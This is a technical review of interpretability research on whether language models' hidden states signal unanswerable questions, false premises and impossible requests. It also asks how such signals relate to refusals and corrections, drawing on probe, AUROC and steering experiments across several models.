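When confidence is plotted horizontally and answerability vertically, the three groups form what Wagner describes as an L shape, with wrong answers at the corner. Wrong answers differ from correct ones mainly in confidence, and from unanswerable questions mainly in answerability score. The other four models show the same pattern. Across all five, correct and wrong answers differ by 0.82 to 1.03 in confidence and by at most 0.12 in answerability score. Wrong answers and unanswerable questions differ by at most 0.32 in confidence and by at least 1.67 in answerability score.

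A strict confidence threshold would still reject many of the unanswerable questions, because their average confidence is well below that of correct answers. But it would also reject many correct answers, and it couldn't separate the questions that need a search from those that need a correction.

The low scores for predicting answerability from confidence also partly reflect how weak these models are. Gemma got only 28% of the answerable questions right, so most of them belong to the group with low confidence. If confidence in each group were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, Gemma's averages would give an AUROC of about 0.53, close to the measured 0.56. With the same averages, a model that got 90% of the answerable questions right would reach about 0.69. Confidence may therefore predict answerability better in stronger models, though this rough estimate of 0.69 is still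 far below 0.98.

### How much of the signal is wording

The bag-of-words result means that question style could explain most of the 0.97 to 0.99 score on SelfAware. Wagner acknowledges this and reports two further checks.

The first check deals with the training labels. The answerability classifier learned from examples in which correct and wrong answers had the same label, so it may have grouped them only because of that. Wagner retrained it without any wrongly answered questions, then tested it on them. They still fell near the correctly answered ones, and the classifier separated them from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98. The labels therefore didn't create the pattern. But the check can't rule out wording as the cause, because the correctly and wrongly answered questions come from the same trivia datasets, and a classifier that only recognised trivia questions would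 also pass.

For the second check, Wagner used a template to write ordinary factual questions about prominent real countries and invented ones. The questions about invented countries have no correct answer. The country questions share no vocabulary or genre with SelfAware's philosophical questions. On Gemma 2 2B, the only model tested, a probe trained on SelfAware scored 0.76 on the country questions, and a probe trained on the country questions scored 0.64 on SelfAware.

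The probe's transfer to questions about invented countries is the best evidence from SelfAware that the signal goes beyond wording. However, output confidence alone scored 0.90 on those questions, better than the transferred probe, because the unfamiliar names lowered the model's confidence. The probe may also have detected familiar names rather than answerability in general. Trivia questions usually name a well-known person or place, while questions about the meaning of life do not, so a probe that detected familiar names could also transfer to invented countries.

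Wagner ran a related test on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-3B, with questions about the capitals, languages and currencies of real but obscure countries such as Nauru. Classifiers using the models' internal states detected the obscure cases with an AUROC of 0.80 to 1.00, compared with 0.42 to 0.55 for output confidence. These questions have answers, so the result is about gaps in the models' knowledge rather than answerability.

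Kamiński and colleagues tested the effect of wording more directly. They trained a model to predict each hidden state from the words in the question, subtracted the prediction, and probed what was left. On SelfAware, the AUROC was still between 0.81 and 0.92 across their six models. So the hidden states contain a good deal of information that word counts don't. Some of that information could still be about style, such as sentence structure, because the unanswerable questions come from a different kind of source than the answerable ones. Settling this would require a set of answerable and unanswerable questions matched for wording.

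### Asking the model

A system could also ask the model about the question. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced two measures for doing this. P(True) is the probability a model gives to a proposed answer being correct. P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, judged without seeing a proposed answer.

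Kadavath and colleagues got P(IK) by training an extra output on models of up to 52 billion parameters, so their method was closer to probing a model than to asking it. To test whether P(IK) only reflected how hard a question is in general, they compared two models that were about equally capable but had different training data. The models were somewhat better at predicting their own successes than each other's, which suggests that at least part of P(IK) is specific to the model.

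Wagner's version needs no training. For P(IK), it prompts the model with "Can you correctly answer the following question?" and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. On SelfAware, this separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.88 on Gemma 2 2B and 0.81 on Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.59 to 0.66 on the three Qwen models. P(True), measured after the model had answered, gave AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.78. So on Gemma, one extra question recovers much of the signal that ordinary confidence misses. But the results vary so much between models that anyone relying on this method would need to test it on their own model.

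### False presuppositions in real questions

CREPE is a harder test because its sound and unsound questions come from the same forum, so they are much more alike in style. Wagner sampled 500 of each and repeated all the measurements except correctness, which was left out because the questions call for long explanations. The premise check in the table is a prompt asking the model whether the question rests on "a false or mistaken premise". The last row gives results for the SelfAware probe on CREPE without retraining. All figures are AUROCs for telling questions with false presuppositions from sound ones.

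| Signal | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence, trained classifier | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| P(IK) | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Premise check | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Bag of words | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Hidden state, logistic probe | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
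| Hidden state, difference of means | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| SelfAware probe | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

Output confidence is nearly useless for detecting false presuppositions, because the models answered questions that contained them about as confidently as sound ones. Wagner limited answers to 24 tokens, which is very short for questions of this kind, so a confidence score for a full explanation might do better.

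The hidden-state probes score much lower on CREPE than on SelfAware, but so does bag of words. On SelfAware, the probes beat bag of words by 0.10 to 0.12. On CREPE, the logistic probes beat it by 0.10 to 0.14 and the difference of means by 0.15 to 0.19. These margins aren't strictly comparable, because SelfAware left little room for improvement above 0.87. Still, the probes seem to score lower on CREPE mostly because the wording of the questions helps less there.

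The difference of means beats the logistic probe on all five models, although it is the simpler method. Overfitting is the most likely explanation, since the logistic probe was trained on at most a few hundred questions. With more training data it might outperform the difference of means, so a hidden-state probe may be able to score higher than 0.78.

Asking about the premise works better than confidence on most models, but the models nearly always rate the question as sound. Qwen2.5-7B's average probability that a question had no false premise was 0.93 for sound questions and 0.84 for questions with false presuppositions. On Gemma 2 2B, the premise check scored only 0.04 below the logistic probe, which could be chance with about 500 test questions. The difference of means scored 0.08 to 0.13 above the premise check on the four models where the check worked at all. Wagner tried only one wording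 of each prompt, on models that didn't reason before replying, so better prompts or stronger models could narrow the gap.

### One signal or several

The SelfAware probe scores between 0.65 and 0.70 on CREPE, not far below the probes trained on CREPE itself. Wagner takes this to mean that the two datasets share one answerability direction, but transfer alone is weak evidence for that. Kamiński and colleagues found that a word-based classifier trained on SelfAware scored about 0.9 on KUQ, another dataset with questions that nobody can answer, because answerable and unanswerable questions differ in style in the same way in both datasets. SelfAware and CREPE have less style in common, but a bag-of-words classifier trained on SelfAware and tested on CREPE is still needed for comparison.

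Kamiński and colleagues tested more directly whether different kinds of unanswerable question share a signal. Their datasets covered three reasons a question can be unanswerable: a maths problem omits a quantity, a passage omits the answer, or nobody knows the answer. Probes transferred well between datasets with the same reason, with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.97 for maths and 0.77 to 0.90 for passages. But a probe trained on SelfAware, which covers questions nobody can answer, scored 0.46 to 0.57 on one of the maths sets. This suggests that such questions have a separate signal.

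Their own checks did not support that conclusion. After they removed the part of the hidden states that words could predict, the same transfer rose to between 0.77 and 0.80 in three of the six models but stayed between 0.53 and 0.63 in the other three. The wording had apparently hidden a shared signal in some models. The results also depended on the layer, and Kamiński and colleagues leave the question open.

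They didn't test false presuppositions, and Wagner's results don't show what the probes detect in CREPE. It could be a conflict between the question and what the model has learned, or a more general sign that a question is odd or difficult. Subtracting the predictable effect of wording from the CREPE states would help narrow this down. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, argue that researchers shouldn't pool false premises with missing evidence or with requests that break a formal rule, because the three differ in what makes them unanswerable and in what a good reply would be.

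## Whether requests that break a genre's rules give stronger signals than factual errors

A question can presuppose something that happens to be false, or it can ask for something that the rules of its subject rule out. Three questions about Shakespeare's Sonnet 18 show the difference.

| Question | Type | A good reply |
|---|---|---|
| What is its first line? | Sound | "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" |
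| Which line names Anne Hathaway? | Factual error | None of them names her. |
| What is its fifteenth line? | Void | A sonnet has only fourteen lines. |

Anyone who knows that a sonnet has fourteen lines can reject a question about the fifteenth line of Shakespeare's Sonnet 18 without having read it. Rejecting a question that assumes the poem names his wife requires knowing the poem, since a sonnet could name her. This is a reason to expect requests that break a genre's rules to leave a clearer trace in a model's hidden states than factual errors do. A model may have seen too little of an obscure sonnet in training to recall whom it names, but it will have seen the fourteen-line rule many times.

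The rule that a sonnet has fourteen lines has exceptions. Shakespeare's Sonnet 99 has fifteen, so a question about its fifteenth line has an answer. Sonnet 18 has no fifteenth line because Shakespeare wrote it with fourteen, and the genre only makes this very likely. By contrast, dividing 84 by zero can never give a number. A request for a sonnet's fifteenth line therefore falls somewhere between a factual error and a request for something impossible.

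The philosopher J. L. Austin called an act a "misfire" if it is void because it doesn't meet the conventions it depends on. For example, if someone who is already married goes through a second wedding, the second marriage is void even if they say all the right words. An insincere promise is not a misfire, because it is still a promise. Asking for the fifteenth line of Sonnet 18 is like a misfire because the request is worded correctly but can't succeed. To be useful, the model should reply that the poem has only fourteen lines.

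No study appears to have directly tested whether breaking a genre's rules produces a stronger internal signal than a factual error does. The indirect evidence available comes from impossible mathematics and code, contradictory or nonsensical sentences, and requests for software that can't exist.

### What "stronger" could mean

A stronger signal could mean better separability, a larger projection or more frequent refusal. Separability is how well a probe distinguishes void requests from sound ones, usually measured by AUROC. Projection is how far void requests lie from sound ones, on average, along a chosen direction. Refusal is a model behavior, and here it includes corrections.

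Average projection and AUROC can rank void requests and factual errors differently. Suppose sound questions have an average score of 0 on some direction, with a standard deviation of 1. Factual errors average 2 with the same spread, while void requests average 3 with a standard deviation of 3. Void requests have the larger average projection, but if the scores follow normal distributions, their AUROC is only about 0.83, compared with 0.92 for factual errors, because about one void request in six scores below the average sound question. Neither measure shows how often the model will object.

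### Impossible mathematics and code

In an EMNLP 2026 paper, Du and Hu studied prompts that break a formal rule, using 800 pairs in mathematics and 800 in Python. Both prompts in a pair involve the same operation, but only one has an answer. The impossible ones include 84 ÷ 0, the inverse of a matrix that has none, and converting the text "abc" into a whole number in Python. They left out the question of the largest prime number because they consider it answerable, presumably with the reply that there isn't one, so even in mathematics people can disagree about which requests have no answer.

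They ran 11 instruction-tuned models, from SmolLM2-1.7B to Llama-3.3-70B, and recorded the hidden state at the last prompt token. Answerable prompts differ from each other in topic and format, which can obscure the signal. Du and Hu therefore found the 100 directions along which the answerable prompts varied most and removed them from every hidden state. If r is what remains, the recognition direction is

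d = (average r of impossible prompts − average r of answerable prompts), scaled to length 1

The score for a new prompt is the cosine between its r and d, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

The average AUROC over the 22 combinations of model and subject was 0.939, with a range from 0.841 for SmolLM2-1.7B on code to 0.993 for Qwen3-32B on mathematics. Without the removal step, the average was 0.907. Du and Hu also tried semantic entropy, which depends only on sampled answers, on 100 mathematics prompts with a Llama model. It scored 0.625, compared with 0.841 for a probe on the same prompts.

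The gap between 0.939 and the 0.78 that Wagner's best probe reached on CREPE doesn't establish that broken rules leave stronger signals than false presuppositions, because it may only reflect how the datasets were built. Wagner's probes did even better on SelfAware, where few questions break any rule.

A better comparison uses FalseQA, a set of 687 questions with false premises and 687 sound ones. Du and Hu applied the direction from mathematics to these questions without refitting it. Across eight models from an earlier round of tests, the AUROC ranged from 0.59 to 0.90, so false premises and impossible mathematics seem to have something in common in the models' hidden states. Most scores are lower than on mathematics, as expected for a direction fitted on mathematics. Du and Hu would also have had to fit a direction on the false premises to compare the strength of the two signals.

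#### Recognition and safety refusal

Du and Hu also asked whether recognising an impossible request uses the same direction as a safety refusal. They computed a safety-refusal direction by subtracting the average hidden state of 50 harmless prompts from that of 50 harmful ones. Its cosine with the recognition direction averaged 0.087, an angle of about 85 degrees. This suggests that training a model to refuse dangerous requests won't automatically make it object to impossible ones.

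The near-right angle between the two directions partly depends on the removal step. With full hidden states, the average cosine was 0.240, and it reached 0.781 for Gemma 3 4B on code. The safety-refusal direction also separated impossible from answerable mathematics prompts with an average AUROC of 0.834. Du and Hu plausibly attribute most of this overlap to topic and format, but the two directions are still more closely related than one would conclude from the 0.087 alone.

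The recognition signal doesn't come from instruction tuning. In six base models, which had not been instruction-tuned, the AUROC on mathematics averaged 0.977.

#### Steering with the recognition direction

Without any intervention, the four models that Du and Hu studied most closely flagged the problem in 31% to 58% of impossible prompts, typically by calling the result undefined or naming the error that Python would raise. None of the replies was an explicit refusal such as "I cannot answer", so counting only refusals would have missed every case in which a model flagged the problem.

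To test whether the recognition direction affects behaviour, the researchers added it to the hidden states of answerable prompts, which should make a model object to them. They also subtracted it from impossible prompts that the model had objected to, which should make it answer. The table gives the percentage of replies that changed as expected, minus the percentage that changed with a random direction of the same size. Each figure is for the most effective of the four strengths tested.

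| Model | Mathematics, adding | Mathematics, subtracting | Code, adding | Code, subtracting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 33 | 38 | 35 | 44 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17 | 48 | 35 | 40 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 | 21 | 37 | 52 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20 | 42 | 22 | 24 |

Every figure is positive, which is good evidence that the direction can influence replies. The sizes are less reliable, because choosing the best of four strengths inflates them and some of the groups are small. Gemma's 40 points on code, for example, amount to about six of the 15 impossible prompts it had objected to. High strengths could also ruin the output, and at the highest, more than 80% of Qwen3-14B's replies to mathematics prompts were gibberish.

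Du and Hu repeated the experiment with questions whose supplied passage lacked the answer. Adding a direction fitted on those questions changed replies by only 4 to 24 points. That range overlaps with the results for mathematics and code, so it is weak evidence that broken rules are easier to act on than missing evidence. Du and Hu didn't try steering on false premises.

### Contradictions, paradoxes and nonsense

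A request for a sonnet's fifteenth line, which doesn't exist, is closer to a contradiction in words than to a failed calculation. *When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) studied such contradictions in Gemma 3 4B. The figures here come from that paper, an earlier version of *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions*.

The experiment used 85 prompts in 17 families of five. Each family had an odd statement, three rewordings of it and a similar but coherent statement. In one family, the odd statement described a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle, and the coherent one described a square drawn inside a circle. Other families used paradoxes, such as "This sentence is false", or puzzles about identity. Lee told the model to classify each statement as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined, and trained probes on the last prompt token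 to separate the coherent statements from the rest.

The best probe, at layer 18 of 34, had a balanced accuracy of 0.79. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on the two groups, so guessing gives 0.5. A classifier given only the number of tokens scored 0.54, and two classifiers based on words or character sequences scored at most 0.52. The model's own answers scored 0.67 because it labelled statements as paradoxes too readily. It gave that label to 58 of the 85 statements, including 8 of the 17 coherent ones.

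The word-based classifiers were a weak test. Lee kept each family together when splitting the data, so a classifier trained on sentences about squares and circles had to classify sentences about ships or barbers. With so few families, it could hardly have learned any useful vocabulary, even if contradictions have a characteristic style. The prompt also asked the model to look for contradictions, so the result doesn't show that a model would detect one in an ordinary request. No category covered statements that are possible but false, so this version can't show whether impossibility produces a stronger signal than falsehood.

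Lee also found that, at layer 12, the direction along which the hidden states varied most accounted for 92% of their variation, and that projections onto it were almost perfectly correlated with vector length. A void request could therefore have a large projection just because its hidden-state vector is longer. Scaling all the vectors to the same length removes this problem.

Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, come closer to comparing different degrees of impossibility. They used sentences about chilling a drink in four ways:

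- with ice, which is probable;
- with snow, which is improbable but possible;
- with fire, which breaks a law of nature;
- with yesterday, which they call inconceivable, because yesterday isn't the kind of thing that can chill a drink.

For each pair of categories, they averaged the differences between the hidden states of matched sentences to get a direction. They then tested whether this direction correctly ranked the two sentences in each new sentence pair. The models came from the GPT-2, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families and had up to 13 billion parameters.

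Inconceivable sentences were the first to become separable from the others, in smaller models, in earlier layers and, in OLMo-2-7B, earlier in training. Probable events became separable from impossible ones next, and improbable events from impossible ones last. A factual error is most like an improbable event, because it describes something that could have been true. If void requests are like inconceivable sentences, this order supports the idea that they give a clearer signal than factual errors.

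A request for a sonnet's fifteenth line may differ from an inconceivable sentence such as "Chilled a drink using yesterday." That sentence sounds wrong to any English speaker, and Lepori and colleagues suggest that models may pick up on such sentences from patterns in how words occur together. "What is the fifteenth line of Sonnet 18?" is ordinary English, and you need to know that sonnets have fourteen lines to object to it.

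### Software that could never exist and software that doesn't

In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) measured how often models object to requests but did not examine the models' hidden states. They wrote 270 coding requests that nobody could properly fulfil and 91 solvable controls. Many of the controls differ from an impossible request by a small edit. They tested 17 open-weight models with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters.

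They distinguish absolute falsehoods, which could never be true, from relative ones, which are false now but could become true. It is an absolute falsehood that a program exists which can decide whether any other program will eventually stop. It is a relative falsehood that a package called "express-fastrouter" exists, because someone could publish one. This distinction is much like the one between a void request and a factual error. The table gives the percentage of requests for which models wrote code based on something false or non-existent.

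| Model size (parameters) | Theoretical impossibilities | Non-existent packages and features |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion (4 models) | 84 | 88 |
| 14 to 32 billion (8 models) | 49 | 71 |
| 80 billion or more (5 models) | 32 | 61 |

Models therefore handled impossible requests better than requests for invented packages, but by only 4 points in the smallest models. The two columns match the absolute and relative kinds only roughly, because the theoretical requests include some for invented algorithms, such as "Zeta-Gradient BFS", which are more like the requests for invented packages.

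Size may not explain the improvement, since the four smallest models are all coding models from 2023 and 2024. The 20- and 120-billion-parameter versions of gpt-oss make a better comparison because they had similar training. The smaller version failed on 30% of theoretical requests and 79% of requests for non-existent packages and features, while the larger version failed on 26% and 80%. A fairly small model can therefore have a large gap between the two failure rates, and increasing its size sixfold hardly changes that gap.

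The gap may depend more on how well the training data covers the relevant fact than on whether the request breaks a rule. Textbooks repeatedly explain that no program can solve the halting problem, but almost no training text mentions that a particular package doesn't exist. To detect a nonexistent package, a model would need something close to a complete list of packages. If this explanation is right, models should handle the fourteen-line rule for sonnets well, because it is also in many textbooks, but do worse with the rules of an obscure verse form.

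Failure rates also depend heavily on how suspicious a request looks. Models wrote code for 94% of requests that named a non-existent JavaScript package, but accepted misspelled names of real packages only 14% of the time. They accepted requests that broke well-known limits on computation, machine learning and security 42% of the time, so they caught simple spelling mistakes more reliably than violations of theorems. Dasu and colleagues also found that models failed on 64% of requests presented as routine documentation work, compared with 43% of those from someone learning the language.

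The models wrongly refused only one of 1,547 solvable requests, so their low refusal rates weren't the result of a trade-off with over-caution. These results describe behaviour, which can differ from what a probe finds. Du and Hu report AUROCs above 0.90 on impossible mathematics for every model of at least 7 billion parameters, while the small coding models rarely rejected impossible requests. The tasks and most of the models differ, so this only hints that strong separability can coexist with few objections.

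### Whether unusual wording explains the difference

Requests that break a genre's rules may look different from factual errors simply because they contain unusual words or combinations of words. A probe could detect "÷ 0", for example, without relying on any general representation of impossibility.

Du and Hu ruled out prompt length and difficulty as simpler explanations. Prompt length predicted whether a prompt was impossible no better than guessing. The recognition direction detected impossible prompts with an AUROC of 0.96, but separated hard from easy answerable prompts with an AUROC of only 0.61. However, they don't report a classifier trained on the wording of the prompts.

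Their results for individual kinds of problem give some idea of how much wording matters. Prompts that asked for the greatest common divisor of a whole number and an irrational one, such as 6 and π, had an AUROC of 1.000 in all eight models with reported results. A program that searched for the irrational number would probably do just as well. Matrices without an inverse are harder to spot because they look much like other matrices, and you have to compare their entries to tell them apart. The AUROC for these was 0.55 for Mistral-7B and Gemma 2, barely better than guessing, but 0.96 for a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Wording may therefore account for much of the signal in some models, while others seem to compute something more.

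The best evidence against an explanation based only on wording comes from sentence pairs with the same words in a different order. Lepori and colleagues included pairs such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", which a classifier that counts words cannot tell apart. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, their directions did at least as well as the probability the model gave each sentence. In smaller models, sentence probability was better at separating probable from inconceivable sentences.

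So hidden states can reflect impossibility that isn't visible in the choice of words. But none of these experiments matched void requests with factual errors, so differences in wording could still explain why void requests seem to give a stronger signal. A request that breaks a genre rule may also give a model fewer cues than the formal examples do. In Kazei's tests, Qwen3-1.7B refused only questions about events after its training cutoff, and nearly all of those questions name a year. A question about a sonnet's fifteenth line has no such familiar cue for refusal.

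### A matched experiment

A fair test would use exactly the same words for requests that break a genre's rules and requests that contain factual errors. One way to do this is to invent two verse forms, the velm and the dask, and state their rules in the prompt. Every prompt would end with the same request, "Write the fifteenth line of a velm for the fifteenth page of Ada's notebook." The prompts would differ only in the order of the numbers before that request.

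| Version | Rule of the genre | Ordinary fact |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | A velm has sixteen lines and a dask has fourteen. | Ada's notebook has sixteen pages and Ben's has fourteen. |
| Void | A velm has fourteen lines and a dask has sixteen. | Ada's notebook has sixteen pages and Ben's has fourteen. |
| Factual error | A velm has sixteen lines and a dask has fourteen. | Ada's notebook has fourteen pages and Ben's has sixteen. |

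A classifier that counts words can't distinguish these versions, and both faults require the same comparison between fifteen and fourteen. Researchers would need to vary which form and which owner come first, so that the order of the numbers doesn't reveal the answer. The test set would also need new names, and half the prompts should mention the notebook before the poem. The prompt shouldn't ask the model to look for errors.

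Researchers could then train one probe to separate requests that break a genre's rules from sound requests, and another to separate requests with factual errors from sound ones, using equal amounts of data. Comparing the two AUROCs would show which fault is easier to detect. They could also scale the hidden states to the same length and project each group onto both probes' directions, which would show how strongly each fault registers and whether the two share a signal. They could use the replies to compare how often the model points out each fault. With about 500 test prompts of each type, a difference of 0.05 between AUROCs near 0.85 would be nearly three standard errors and unlikely to arise by chance.

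Because the prompt states the rules, this experiment tests how a model processes them, not what it has learned about real genres. A second experiment could ask the three kinds of question about many real sonnets, both famous and obscure. The questions' wording could no longer match perfectly, so the researchers would have to compare each probe with the best text-only classifier on the same splits, as Kazei does. If void requests had the stronger signal in both experiments, the broken rule would be the most likely cause. A difference only among real sonnets would suggest an effect of wording or of how well the model has learned the rule.

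Sonnet 99 would be a useful addition to the second experiment because it has fifteen lines. If the question about its fifteenth line produced the same internal signal as the one about Sonnet 18, the model would probably be applying the general fourteen-line rule without using information specific to that poem. A system that relied on that signal would reject an answerable question.

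## What turns an internal signal into a refusal or a correction

A probe can separate answerable from unanswerable questions even when the model answers both, so information that a probe can decode doesn't necessarily affect the reply. To test whether it does, researchers change the hidden states while the model runs and check whether the reply changes. Most of these experiments used models with about 2 to 9 billion parameters, and they explain refusals better than premise corrections.

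### Familiar and unfamiliar names

In the best-known account of refusals, *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) asked the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders to find features at the last token of each name, and compared how often each feature was active for known and unknown entities.

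Some features separated known from unknown entities across all four entity types. In Gemma 2 2B, a known-entity feature was active for "Michael Jordan" and the film *12 Angry Men*, and an unknown-entity feature was active for the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the non-existent film *20 Angry Men*. Adding the unknown-entity feature's direction to the hidden states made the chat version refuse nearly every question about unknown entities, and even refuse to say where LeBron James was born. Adding the known-entity direction had a weaker effect, but it could make the model invent a birth date for a non-existent player called Wilson Brown.

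Both features came from autoencoders trained on the base model, so instruction tuning probably linked refusals to a signal that already existed. The unknown-entity direction also weakened the attention that normally carries facts from a name to the end of the prompt, so it may impair recall as well as encourage refusal.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a fuller mechanism in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model refuses by default because the chat format alone activates a group of features that promote replies such as "I apologize, but I cannot find a definitive record". It answers when other features, which respond to familiar names and topics, suppress these refusal features. The table shows how this works for a known name, an unknown name and a half-familiar one.

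| Request | Familiarity features | Refusal features | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Strongly active | Suppressed | Basketball |
| Which sport does Michael Batkin play? | Not active | Active | Says it can't find a record of him |
| Name one paper by Andrej Karpathy. | Weakly active | Suppressed enough to allow an answer | Names a famous paper he didn't write |

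When asked to name a paper by Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model recognizes his name strongly enough to suppress the refusal, but it can't recall a paper and produces a plausible guess. When the researchers weakened the familiarity features on this request, the model eventually refused. When they strengthened the same features for Michael Batkin, it named a seemingly random sport. The refusal features are also active when the model questions a user's premise, so refusals and corrections may share part of this mechanism. However, the researchers tested these interventions only on refusals.

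Activating the features for unknown names unexpectedly failed to make the model refuse the question about Michael Jordan. The interventions that did work often required pushing features far beyond their normal values, so it is unclear whether the features matter as much in ordinary use.

### Changes within the normal range

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this on Gemma 2 2B. They first repeated the published steering, which uses the unknown-entity feature to add a vector about twice as long as the hidden state. On 400 questions about unknown entities, this raised abstention (refusals and premise corrections) from 33% to 79%. They then set the feature to a value near the top of its normal range, only at the last token of the name. Abstention rose by 1.5 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no change. When they instead set it at that token to the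 extreme value that the published steering reaches, abstention rose by 12 points.

They also swapped values between matched questions, one about a known entity and one about an unknown entity. If the model uses a feature to decide whether to abstain, copying its value from the unknown-entity question into the known-entity question should make abstention more common. Che and Li measure the effect as

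share installed = (abstention after copying − abstention before) / (abstention on unknown − abstention on known)

A share of 1 means that copying the value makes the model abstain on known entities as often as on unknown ones. Copying in the other direction, from known to unknown entities, gives the share of the difference in abstention that is removed. Gemma abstained 27.7 percentage points more often on unknown entities, so a share of 0.12 is only about 3 points. The table shows the results for the two published features and for an ordinary difference-of-means direction between known and unknown entities.

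| What Che and Li swapped | Model | Share installed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature | Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Known-entity feature | Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Difference of means | Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Difference of means | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 |

None of the four effects for the published features is clearly different from zero. This is good evidence that the two features do little by themselves, but weaker evidence that familiarity doesn't control refusal. The unknown-entity feature separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of only 0.745, so it could hardly have produced the whole difference in behaviour.

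The Llama result supports a link between familiarity and refusal. Copying a normal value of the difference-of-means direction from an unknown entity to a known one raised abstention by about 40 of a possible 45 points. But copying the known-entity value into questions about unknown entities barely reduced abstention. One likely reason is that copies of the same information remain in other tokens or layers. Gemma showed the opposite pattern, in which the direction contributed to abstention but was not enough to produce it. No one could have predicted either result from a probe's AUROC.

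Gemma 2 2B's behaviour without steering also fits poorly with a default refusal, since it failed to abstain on two thirds of the questions about unknown entities. Some of those names may have been partly familiar to Gemma, as Karpathy's was to Claude 3.5 Haiku, but Gemma doesn't necessarily share Haiku's default of refusing.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found an even sharper contrast between detection and control in Gemma 2 2B. They asked the model 50 questions about invented entities, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 about real ones. A probe separated the two groups perfectly from layer 5 onwards, but adding the difference-of-means direction to the hidden states made the model refuse less often and invent more answers.

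They explain this by the angle of about 83 degrees between a direction built to detect uncertainty and one that promotes refusal words such as "cannot". Instruction tuning barely changed this angle, which they take as evidence that the gap arises in pretraining. However, they built both directions from the matrix that turns hidden states into token scores, so the stable angle may show only that instruction tuning hardly changed that matrix.

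The angle between two directions is also weak evidence of control, as Galeone and colleagues acknowledge after finding that it doesn't predict which behaviours they can steer. Du and Hu's recognition direction, for example, affected replies even though it was at about 85 degrees to the safety-refusal direction. The failed steering is better evidence that a direction can be useful for detection but have little effect on behaviour.

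Galeone and colleagues had more success after turning the detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction. The model then refused 73% of questions with obviously invented names and 60% of questions about plausible inventions, such as the "Treaty of Valmora". It wrongly refused only one of 55 questions about real things.

### Choosing an opening and knowing a fact

Kazei tested whether changing a hidden state just before the reply begins would turn Qwen3-1.7B's confabulations into refusals. Kazei added a vector once, to the last prompt token's hidden state after the final layer, and tried three directions for it: one from a probe that separates refusals from confabulations, one from an autoencoder feature that promotes the word "As", and one optimised directly to make refusal openings likely.

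The three directions are between 50 and 81 degrees apart, but all of them worked. The table shows the percentage of confabulations whose first word changed to a typical refusal opening, by the length of the added vector relative to the hidden state. The last column shows the percentage that became full refusals in a separate test on 30 confabulations, where the added vector was about 0.9 times as long as the hidden state.

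| Direction | Length 0.12 | Length 0.30 | Length 0.91 | Full refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 22 | 35 | 92 | 30 |
| Autoencoder feature | 40 | 91 | 100 | 27 |
| Optimised | 54 | 100 | 100 | 30 |

Directions this far apart can have the same effect because they only need to share the part that raises the score of a refusal word. Suppose a vector has three numbers and the first controls the score of the refusal word "As". Adding (1, 3, 0) or (1, 0, 3) raises that score equally, although the two vectors are about 84 degrees apart. Finding a direction that causes refusals therefore doesn't show that it is the only one, or the one the model normally uses. Random vectors of the same length had much weaker effects.

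Most of the replies that opened like refusals still gave a wrong answer. Jacques Audiard directed *Emilia Pérez*, but when asked who directed it, the model named Luis Llosa. After the push, it began its reply with "As of 2024" and named Miguel Ángel Martínez instead of declining to answer.

To see whether the hidden-state change did anything beyond choosing the first word, Kazei left the hidden states unchanged and forced the model to start with "As". This produced full refusals for 11 of the 30 confabulations (37%). Forcing it to start with "No" produced full refusals for 27%. Forcing the opening worked about as well as steering, though 30 replies are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

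Kazei also pushed the hidden states away from refusal. At the strongest setting, 23 of 30 refusals became wrong answers and only about two became correct. The same push left 28 of 30 correct answers correct. Kazei also pushed correct answers towards refusal by adding a vector about 0.9 times as long as the hidden state. After this push, 63% of the replies opened like refusals, but 57% of the replies still gave the right answer.

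These results support a distinction between how the model begins a reply and whether it knows the answer. A reply that starts "As of 2024" can end in a refusal, a correct name or an invented one. The reverse push was a weak test for hidden knowledge because every refusal concerned an event after the training cutoff, so the model had probably never seen most of the answers. A better test would use questions that the model refuses in one context but answers correctly in another.

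Kazei found no similar way to control correctness. Pushing Qwen3-1.7B along a direction that predicts correct answers fixed 17% of wrong answers at the strongest setting, but so did pushing the opposite way. The pushes seem to have changed a few answers that were already nearly right. This makes sense because one direction can favour the word "As" for any question, but answering "Willy Brandt" and answering "Jacques Audiard" require different facts.

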